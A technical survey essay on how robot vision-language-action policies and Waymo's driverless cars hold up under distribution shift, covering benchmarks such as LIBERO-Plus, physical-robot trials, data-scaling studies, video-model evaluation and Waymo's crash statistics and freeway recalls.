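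Ignoring the instruction is a more serious problem. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on one group of tasks, which involve picking up a particular object. Only the long, multi-step tasks became clearly harder. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the arm almost never fetched it. In nearly all the attempts they examined, the arm carried out the original task.

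Like the CoinRun agent, the policy kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. This is probably because each training scene already revealed which object to fetch, so the policy could succeed without using the instruction.

Fei and colleagues' results are less extreme than their conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions. Rewording the instruction lowered the ten policies' scores by 25 points on average, and a policy that ignored the text entirely would have lost nothing. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% of its normal value. The text clearly affects what this policy does, even though the policy often fails to act on the meaning.

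The clearest case of a policy ignoring an input comes from Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*. They trained ACT, a small policy with no robot pre-training, and π0.5, a large VLA, on 28 simulated one-armed and two-armed tasks. ACT's success rate hardly changed when they paraphrased the instruction, deleted it, or replaced it with random English words or another task's instruction. The table shows how much of its success π0.5 lost on the two-armed tasks.

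| Change to the instruction | Relative loss of success, π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 63.6% |
| No instruction | 72.2% |
| Another task's instruction | 87.8% |
| Random words | 91.2% |

Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction, yet a robustness score based on these tests would rank it far above π0.5. The score would be misleading because the four changes require different responses. π0.5's loss of 63.6% after a paraphrase is a weakness, since the policy should still do the same task. But when the instruction is replaced with one for another task, a policy that follows instructions should stop doing the original task, so ACT's steady success at it is a failure.

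To detect whether a policy ignores an input, a test must change that input in a way that also changes the correct action. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) introduces such a benchmark, RoboTwin-IF, which gives a policy different instructions in the same or similar scenes. The paper attributes ignored instructions partly to fine-tuning. Benchmark training sets contain few scenes and few ways of phrasing an instruction, and the test scenes look much the same, so a policy can score well by recognising the scene. To address this, the paper proposes mixing some of the original training data into fine-tuning.

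### Equal normal scores with different results under shift

Comparing two policies with the same normal score doesn't require a fitted baseline, because any baseline would predict the same shifted score for both. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for its method, DILL.

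The method first trains an encoder on pairs of video clips that show the same robot movement but differ in viewpoint, background, camera or image quality. The encoder learns to give both clips nearly the same vector, while a second encoder learns to represent the visual differences. The policy then learns to copy the demonstrated actions and to predict the first encoder's vector for the next few frames. This prediction encourages the policy to represent how the task will develop and to leave out incidental details such as the viewpoint. A further penalty keeps the policy's representation of the current frame separate from those details.

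Kim and colleagues trained a comparison policy with the same architecture on the same altered clips, but only to copy actions. Both policies used only the scene camera, and neither trained on images from LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Normal | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
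| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

Based on the normal scores, a developer would have no reason to choose DILL, but it succeeds almost twice as often as the control after the visual changes. Its relative robustness over the control is 30.9 points, and its advantage in effective robustness must be about as large under any reasonable baseline. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of ten unrelated training procedures, because the two policies differ mainly in their training objective.

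The comparison is weaker evidence of how DILL would handle unfamiliar kinds of change, because the four changes tested resemble the four kinds of alteration in the encoder's training. Kim and colleagues also used a physical arm to test shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which the encoder's training had left out. DILL succeeded in 82.0% of those attempts, compared with 64.0% for a plain policy. DILL isn't the best choice for every change, though. With new backgrounds, it succeeds in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 93.6% for OFT-w.

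In another of their experiments, the camera filmed one group of training tasks only from the left and another group only from the right. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints. A plain behaviour-cloning policy never completed the task in its instruction, and it scored 0.73 on a 0-to-1 measure of how often a policy did a task from the other group instead. It had learned to choose the task from the viewpoint rather than the instruction. DILL completed the right task in 58% of attempts and scored only 0.05 on the same measure. A version that predicted ordinary video features, which still included the viewpoint, never succeeded, so predicting the future wasn't enough by itself.

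### Keeping pre-trained features

Fine-tuning can damage the features of a pre-trained image model, and the same may happen when developers turn a vision-language model into a robot policy. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this. They kept one image encoder frozen beside a trainable one, wrote the robot's actions as strings of digits so the language model could produce them like ordinary text, and trained on image-and-text data alongside robot data.

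With OpenVLA, the full recipe raised success from 35.0% to 78.5% in simulated scenes that resemble the training data, and from 52.4% to 76.6% in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, textures, objects and camera positions. Most of the improvement in the changed scenes comes from a better policy in general, since success rose even more in the familiar scenes. The original OpenVLA did better in the changed scenes than in the familiar ones, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty for reasons other than the shift.

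The frozen encoder's effect is easier to judge because removing it hardly changed success in familiar scenes, which was 78.5% with it and 78.2% without it. In changed scenes, success was 76.6% with it and 73.1% without it. When Grover and colleagues paraphrased the instruction to pick up a can, the policy with the frozen encoder succeeded in 84.5% of attempts, against 62.5% without it, but it had also done better with the original wording. On a second task, it did slightly worse after paraphrasing. These results suggest that the encoder has a modest benefit under shift, far smaller than DILL's.

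*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* argues that in-domain benchmarks can't show whether pre-training has produced a more general policy. On LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a benchmark with two-armed robots, some policies without large-scale robot pre-training matched or outperformed π0.5 and other pre-trained policies. The Qwen team instead uses OOD tests such as LIBERO-Plus, where its own model does substantially better than π0.5.

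The team has an interest in this conclusion because it pre-trained its model on about 38,100 hours of robot and human manipulation data. Still, DILL's results support the general point that nearly equal in-domain scores can hide a large difference. *Colosseum V2* offers some further support. ACT had a higher normal success rate than π0.5 on both one-armed tasks (29.2% against 21.2%) and two-armed tasks (44.5% against 12.6%), but it lost about 29 points under visual changes, while π0.5 lost 8 to 10. π0.5 may have lost less partly because its success rate was lower to begin with.

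LIBERO-Plus doesn't clearly separate policies with and without robot pre-training either. *CogACT2* (2026) lists total scores of 84.4% for π0.5 and 82.2% for Cosmos Policy, which had no robot pre-training. An OOD benchmark can show differences between policies that don't appear on an ordinary benchmark, but those differences don't have to come from pre-training.

### LIBERO-Plus scores in late 2026

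The final version of LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered tasks. It is a little harder than Fei and colleagues' first set of tests because they removed many tasks that all or most of their reference policies could solve. OpenVLA-OFT had the highest total score, 69.6%, among the policies they hadn't trained on altered scenes. About a year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a policy that scores 98.2% on ordinary LIBERO, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7%. The next table also includes results from *CogACT2*, *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *PLaW-VLA* (2026). None of these policies had trained on the benchmark's altered scenes.

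| Policy | All changes (%) | Moved camera (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ΔWAM | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| ZimaBlue | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| π0.5 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| VLA-JEPA | 79.5 | 63.3 |
| PLaW-VLA | 72.7 | 41.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 |

The best total has risen by 18 points, but a higher total doesn't reliably mean a higher score with a moved camera. The rank correlation between total and camera score is only 0.07, even though the camera tasks count towards the total. Leap-VLA has the lowest total and the second-best camera score. A developer who expects someone to knock the camera out of place should compare policies by camera score, and could reasonably reject the one with the highest total.

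Other kinds of change produce similar contrasts. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 96.9% success under new lighting but 53.8% when the arm starts in a new position. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy completed all 500 normal attempts on one group of tasks but succeeded on 83.4% of their altered versions. On another group, its success rate fell from 97.6% to 75.4%.

Training on altered scenes can almost eliminate the drop in success caused by camera changes. After training on the LIBERO-Plus training set, ZimaBlue's camera score rose from 58.1% to 95.4%. Fei and colleagues trained OFT-m on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, which raised its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees, so the test was no longer far from the training data. Success rose much less, from 21.7% to 30.3%, when the arm started in new positions,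 which the recordings didn't include.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty by how many of four reference policies solved each one, from level 1, where all four succeeded, to level 5, where none did. *Leap-VLA* reports that its policy solved 80.4% of the tasks at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5. Its overall success rate is almost the same as that of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the four. A new policy may therefore fail on tasks that earlier policies solved, even if its overall score is about the same as theirs. Each altered task is attempted only once, so chance accounts for some of these differences.

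### Delays, missing sensors and blocked views

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what a policy perceives. *LIBERO-MOR* also covers what happens after the policy has chosen an action, such as a delayed or lost command. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLAs on 22 kinds of change at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 attempts. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% under normal conditions and averaged between 40% and 63% under the changes.

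The policies ranked similarly with and without the changes, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Averaging over 22 changes probably contributes to this by evening out weaknesses to particular ones. But GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% normally, then 57.4% and 49.7% under the changes. Each policy's normal score came from only 200 attempts, so each 95% is uncertain by about three points.

Blocking part of the camera image lowered success the most, with policies keeping an average of 33% of their normal success rate. When actions arrived one to five steps late, the policies kept an average of 48%. Ordinary image benchmarks don't include such delays, and even a perfect image encoder wouldn't guarantee that a policy could handle them. Motion blur affected some policies much more than others. UniVLA kept 2% of its normal success rate, while another policy kept 69%.

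When Chen and colleagues removed all readings of the robot's own joints and position, three policies kept at most 7% of their normal success. The other four did about as well as when only a tenth of the readings were missing, which suggests that they rely little on this input.

Some of the losses are hard to interpret because they don't grow with the strength of the change. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its normal success at every level of motion blur, and five policies kept 60% to 73% with one irrelevant clause added. A policy might be sensitive to even the slightest change, or something else in the procedure for the altered attempts might lower every policy's success. Running that procedure with the strength of the change set to zero would distinguish the two explanations. Until then, the differences between policies and between kinds of change are more informative than the overall drop.

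### Following the same attempt with and without a change

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran each attempt twice, once with a change and once without, using the same starting state and random seed. It tested GR00T N1.5 on four long kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce, with 80 pairs of attempts for each condition. Without a change, the model succeeded in 73.8% of attempts.

With the scene camera turned by up to 2 degrees, four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the success rate did not change. Under moderately dimmer light, five successes became failures and seven failures became successes. The average success rates hide these changes, an effect Wei and colleagues described for image classifiers.

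For a robot, however, tiny differences can compound, so a changed outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the shift made that attempt harder or easier. A different random seed might also change the outcome, so it would be useful to compare the number of outcomes that change under the shift with the number that change between two normal runs.

Stronger blur clearly lowered success, to 55.0%, then 22.5%, then zero. At the strongest level, all 59 attempts that had succeeded without blur failed before completing the first stage. Wang and colleagues also found that changes with the same average effect can cause failures at different points in the task. Mild blur and a camera turned by up to 6 degrees both lowered success by 18.8 percentage points, but 36% of the new failures under blur came before the first stage was complete, compared with 19% for the turned camera. A robot that fails at the start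 may be easier to supervise than one that fails while holding a full pan.

These results cover only one policy and four tasks because few others worked well enough under normal conditions. Wang and colleagues considered 16 tasks and required at least 12 successes in 20 normal attempts. GR00T N1.5 met that standard on four tasks. Of two other VLAs, one succeeded in 1 of 40 normal attempts and the other in 2 of 40, so a distribution shift could barely lower their success rates.

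## Trials on physical robots

A trial on a physical robot includes things that a simulator leaves out or gets wrong, such as slipping grippers, soft materials and slow responses. Each trial also takes a person's time to arrange the scene, watch the robot and judge the result. Researchers who can run only a few hundred trials per policy have to choose between testing many conditions roughly and testing a few well.

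### The Toyota Research Institute study

A team at the Toyota Research Institute chose to test a few conditions well. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the team asked whether training on many tasks first makes a policy better and more robust at a single task. It pre-trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, 545 of them its own recordings of 532 tasks and the rest from public datasets. It then compared up to three policies with the same architecture on each test task:

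- the pre-trained policy without further training (only on tasks included in pre-training)
- the pre-trained policy after fine-tuning on that task's demonstrations
- a single-task policy, trained only on those demonstrations.

The physical robots had two arms. For each starting arrangement, an operator ran the policies in random order without knowing which one was in control. Between runs, the operator matched the scene to a stored camera image. The team ran 1,800 real attempts this way, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. It also ran more than 47,000 simulated attempts, usually 200 per combination. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases.

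The simulated shifts changed the lighting, textures and camera settings, and sometimes added stray objects. On the physical robots, the team either moved the task to a robot station that wasn't used in that task's demonstrations or used new objects among clutter. The table shows the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned policy did significantly better than the single-task policy.

| Tasks | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
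|---|---|---|
| Simulated, included in pre-training | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Physical, included in pre-training | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulated, new and short | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated, new and long | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The five physical comparisons under shift come from three tasks, two of which the team tested under both kinds of shift. When the team pooled the physical tasks, the fine-tuned policy won both in normal conditions and under shift. But the clearest sign that its advantage grows under shift, the rise from 3 wins to 10, comes from the simulator. An advantage was also harder to detect in the physical trials. With 50 attempts per policy and success rates near 50%, a difference must be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with about 10 points for 200 attempts.

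Pre-training may matter most when demonstrations are scarce. In published trials under normal conditions, on a task with 49 demonstrations, the fine-tuned policy put a kiwi in the centre of the table in 82% of attempts, compared with 44% for the single-task policy. For turning a mug the right way up, which had 490 demonstrations, the rates were 88% and 84%. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained policy succeeded in only 20% of kiwi attempts and 56% of mug attempts.

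In simulation, however, the fine-tuned policy succeeded at the kiwi task in only 9% of attempts. Many attempts failed because the robot never left its starting position. The simulator stopped attempts at a fixed time, while operators let a physical robot continue as long as it was making progress, but the physical success rate is still 70% after applying the simulator's time limit. Because this difference is so large, it is uncertain how far the simulated robustness results apply to physical robots.

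The team chose its physical shifts after informally testing many candidates. It preferred shifts that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make most attempts fail. This makes sense for comparing policies, because two policies that always fail can't be ranked. But it means the success rates under shift don't estimate how well a robot would cope with whatever changes it meets in use.

The comparisons also don't account for variation between training runs, which D'Amour and colleagues found could be large for image classifiers under shift. A programming error illustrates how easily developers can miss such differences. After the tests, the team discovered that it had rescaled some of the pre-training data incorrectly. Correcting the error made little difference to the pre-trained policy's performance in normal simulated conditions, but under shift the corrected policy did significantly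 better on 4 of 16 tasks.

### Why counting wins doesn't measure effective robustness

Effective robustness (ρ) compares a policy's success under shift with the success predicted from its score under normal conditions. A count of statistically significant wins also depends on the number of attempts and how close the success rates are to 0% or 100%.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 95% of 200 normal attempts and policy B in 90% of another 200. The difference isn't significant at the 5% level. A shift then divides both policies' odds of success by 9, which lowers A to 68% and B to 50%. A now outperforms B by a clearly significant margin. But if the shift does the same to every ordinary policy's odds, both policies lie exactly on the baseline, and ρ is zero for each.

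The number of tasks the fine-tuned policy wins can fall when success rates are near 0%. On the long simulated tasks, it fell from three to one under shift because both policies rarely succeeded. When the Toyota team measured the share of each task's steps that the policies completed, the fine-tuned policy won on four of the five tasks, both with and without the shift.

The rise from 3 wins to 10 may still reflect effective robustness. Testing this would require a baseline from many ordinary policies, or pairs of policies with the same success rate under normal conditions.

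### Physical policies with equal normal scores

Two other hardware studies include such pairs. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies on a two-armed robot that had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. They planned 50 attempts for each policy, task and condition. The table gives average success rates in percent.

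| Policy | Training conditions | Objects moved | New objects, also moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

π0 has a large lead to begin with, so the averages alone don't show how much of its later lead is effective robustness. The dish task does. In training conditions, π0 succeeded in 87% of attempts and ACT in 86%. When the objects moved, the rates were 85% and 36%, and with new objects they were 81% and 12%. Because the two had almost the same normal score, their values of ρ differ by nearly 70 points. Some of the published rates, including 87%, can't come from exactly 50 attempts, but an error in the number of attempts could hardly explain a difference this large.

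The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because π0 and ACT differ in size and architecture as well as pre-training. π0 had pre-trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while ACT learned each task only from its 100 or 200 demonstrations. Pre-training can't be sufficient, because RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT were also extensively pre-trained and did badly everywhere. In about 80% of attempts, their grippers reached roughly the right place but missed the grasp, sometimes by less than a centimetre. Both policies lost about half of their success when the objects moved, and only a little more when the objects were new. Zhang and colleagues interpret that small further loss as a sign that the two policies understand objects well. A simpler explanation is that their success rates were already down to 6% or 7% and couldn't fall much further.

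π0 is no longer its developer's newest model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a successor, π0.7, which the company designed to recombine skills learned in training.

The other study changed the camera position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared its own method with a policy trained on a mixture of camera views. The tasks were putting a battery in a box, taking headphones off a stand and closing a laptop. With familiar camera positions, the comparison policy succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts and the new one in 79. With unfamiliar positions, the comparison policy succeeded in 48 and the new one in 67. The difference in ρ of about 21 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the attempts were independent. But each task had only three unfamiliar camera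 positions, so the result is stronger evidence about those positions than about camera changes in general.

### More places and more objects

Developers can also try to make a policy robust by varying its demonstrations. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Most of the experiments used two tasks: pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

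The researchers trained policies on between 1 and 32 pairs, each consisting of one place and one object, and tested them with new objects in new places. They scored each attempt by how well the robot completed the steps of the task, with a maximum of 1. If S is the average score and X the number of training pairs, the gap to a perfect score approximately followed a power law,

1 − S = βX^α,

where α is negative. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. With 32 pairs, the measured score was 0.933. Together these figures imply an α of about −0.5, so halving the remaining gap would take nearly four times as many pairs. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since the curve rests on only six points and none of them is above 32 pairs.

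Adding demonstrations from the same places soon stopped raising the score. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of place and object, the score levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. In a separate experiment with a single object, adding places raised the score even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues trained policies for four tasks on 32 pairs of environments and objects, with 50 demonstrations per pair. The policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in eight new environments. The researchers describe five attempts per environment, or 40 per task, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%. The standard deviation of success rates between environments was 10 to 19 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 12 to 16 points with so few attempts, so the results can't show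 whether a policy fails consistently in some environments.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, found similar gains from training on more kinds of object. Their policies receive a camera image with a box drawn around the target. They trained 76 policies on 1 to 16 kinds of object and tested each 480 times on 16 new objects in a new place. Policies for four tasks succeeded in 87% to 92% of attempts after training on 16 kinds of object.

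An exponential curve fitted Wu and colleagues' results better than a power law did (an R² of 0.994 against 0.944 for throwing away rubbish, and 0.999 against 0.992 for fetching a drink). They conclude that performance levels off instead of growing without limit, as a power law implies. But Lin and colleagues' power law describes the gap between the score and 1, so the score it predicts never exceeds 1 either. The remaining dispute is over how quickly the gap closes and whether part of it would persist however many objects the training data contained. Each curve covers only five different numbers of objects, too few to settle this.

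*π0.5* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training household robots in more places. Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples constant. It tested them in mock homes on tasks such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, so working in unfamiliar homes reduced its performance little on these tasks.

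That result also depended on other training data, including recordings of other robots, as well as images and text from the web. Policies trained without these sources performed much worse, even when their training data included data from the test homes.

### How far the parallel with CLIP holds

Variety in the training data also helped CLIP, but mainly when it covered the kind of image in the test. CLIP lost most of its advantage on drawings and paintings when researchers removed such pictures from its training data. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot policies, in what appear to be simulated scenes. Training on more scenes with one object raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method, but the gain didn't carry over to new objects. When the researchers trained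 on eight tasks in total, varying the scenes worked better than varying the objects for new scenes, and the reverse was true for new objects.

The kind of variety in a dataset therefore matters. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a policy trained on pooled data from 22 robots, whose success at new skills rose from 27.3% to 75.8%. This result supports training on many robots but doesn't show that training in many places helps.

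The question of whether CLIP's tests were really OOD also applies to robot tests. After a policy has trained in 104 locations, another home may be largely similar to its training data. This helps a developer who wants to sell robots for ordinary homes, but a test in a new home gives much less evidence of how the same robot would perform in a workshop or with a damaged camera.

The comparison with CLIP is weaker for effective robustness. Lin and colleagues tested their policies only in new places or with new objects, so they have no ID score for calculating a robustness gap or ρ. More varied demonstrations may simply have improved the policies both ID and OOD.

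Robot demonstrations are also much scarcer than web images, so policies still depend on image encoders trained on other data. When Lin and colleagues trained a water-pouring policy on the same varied demonstrations, it scored 0.90 with a fully fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, 0.03 with an encoder trained from scratch, and 0.00 with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Full fine-tuning was essential here, even though fully fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it less robust. One possible reason is that demonstrations from 32 places cover much of the variation in the test, far more than ImageNet's photographs cover in a test set of artwork.

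Web data can also supply knowledge about objects that don't appear in the demonstrations. In the π0.5 experiments, removing web data made no significant difference to the household tasks but clearly reduced success when the instruction named an unfamiliar kind of object.

Researchers can measure the benefits of variety more easily without running a robot. *EgoVerse* (2026) found that recordings of people in more scenes improved an offline measure of generalisation, even with the amount of data held constant, but acknowledges that the measure doesn't directly capture robot performance. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the error in predicting actions on held-out demonstrations often didn't correlate with real performance, which is a reason for caution with such measures.

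### How few conditions the trials cover

Researchers can collect demonstrations in many places, but to test a policy in a new place, they have to take the robot there or build a replica of the place. These studies therefore tested in far fewer places than they trained in, as did *RoboPocket* (2026), which used Lin and colleagues' results to check the quality of its own data.

| Study | Places in training | New places in testing |
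|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 32 | 8 |
| *π0.5* | about 100 | 6 rooms in real homes, plus mock rooms |
| *RoboPocket* | 32 | 3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 1 |

Other studies divided their attempts differently. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) uses results from a test of five policies in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, with 120 attempts per policy but only three per task. In *H-VLA* (2026), the three main policies had 228 attempts each, while two others were not tested on the new scenes and objects. *ScaleVLA* (2026) gave each policy ten ID attempts and 15 OOD attempts. If a policy succeeds in 9 of 15 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 36% to 80%.

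Physical trials cannot cover every combination of changes. The simulated LIBERO-Plus benchmark has seven kinds of change. Even if each were only present or absent, there would be 128 combinations. Testing one policy on one task 50 times under each combination would take 6,400 attempts, more than three times as many as in the whole physical part of the Toyota study.

### Predicting real success with a video model

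Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried to cover more conditions by generating them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), it used Veo, a model that generates video, after fine-tuning it on robot recordings. The method has four steps:

1. An image generator edits a photograph of a normal scene, for example by adding a toy or changing the cloth behind the objects.
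2. A version of Veo generates matching images for the robot's other three cameras.
3. The policy chooses actions from these images, and Veo generates what the cameras would show next. This continues for eight seconds.
4. People watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. It ran more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks, testing eight versions of a policy in normal conditions and five of those versions under shift. The shifts were a new background, a small stray object, a large stray object and a new object to handle.

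For the policy that did best in normal conditions, the video model correctly predicted that stray objects would reduce success the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level with so few conditions. The ranking errors were also small, however, averaging 6 percentage points on the measure that Dong and colleagues used for image encoders. The predictions also ranked the five policies well when the background changed and when stray objects were present.

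The videos were less useful for new objects, partly because all the policies did badly and so were hard to tell apart. They did reveal one cause of failure. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a more familiar banana instead.

The predicted success rates were consistently too low, so they are better for comparing policies than for deciding whether one is reliable enough to use. Veo also simulates contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and sometimes an object appears from nowhere. Its eight-second videos are too short for most household tasks, which took π0.5 two to five minutes in real homes.

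Generated scenes can still be useful where a real test would be dangerous. The team looked for instructions that are safe in some scenes and harmful in others. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team reproduced both failures with real robots and props. A search like this can find hazards before anyone gets hurt, but finding none wouldn't show that a policy is safe, because testers may not have thought of a dangerous scene, or Veo may have predicted the contact incorrectly.

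## The record of driverless cars in service

Driverless cars provide far more field evidence than trials of physical robots do. They have covered hundreds of millions of miles, in traffic and weather that no researcher chose. Much of the public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

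### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The comparison has four steps:

1. Waymo counts the injury crashes that it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It includes them whoever was at fault, and divides by the miles its cars drove.
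2. For human drivers, it takes police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and divides the number of passenger vehicles in injury crashes by the miles such vehicles drove.
3. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.
4. It weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

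The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

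The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the overall difference. If Waymo makes it by dividing the police-reported crash rate by 0.68, leaving it out would reduce the difference from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those were also 82% less frequent.

Empty cars could also lower Waymo's injury rate, since they have no occupants to injure, but the airbag results suggest that this explains little of the difference. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). However, their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the result for airbags is similar. Waymo also counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

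The result depends more on San Francisco. The human rate there is so high that the city accounts for over half of the injury crashes Waymo expects of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall difference would be about 73%.

A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore had the smallest advantage of the three cities in the Institute's study, although it had the largest in Waymo's own analysis.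 The two evidently counted crashes differently, because the Institute's crash rate for Waymo is almost twice Waymo's own injury rate. Both support a large average advantage, but its size in any one city depends on which crashes the analysts count and which human drivers they use for comparison.

### Conditions outside the comparison

Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

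The analysis also pools every version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments support this concern, because retraining an image classifier could change its accuracy under shift while leaving its ID accuracy the same. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it evaluates each new release before using it.

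Waymo's figures show how its cars did on average in the conditions they met. Waymo doesn't report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so nobody can calculate the robustness gap or effective robustness used in the image surveys. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still do badly in one uncommon situation.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reports that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. It also reports that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

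Waymo stopped driving on freeways and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. The company also improved its information about planned closures and allowed remote staff to help more.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering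 zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls that, according to Rivers, appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had updated the software for the second problem before it filed the recall. It had no final fix for the closed-lane problem by 30 November and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

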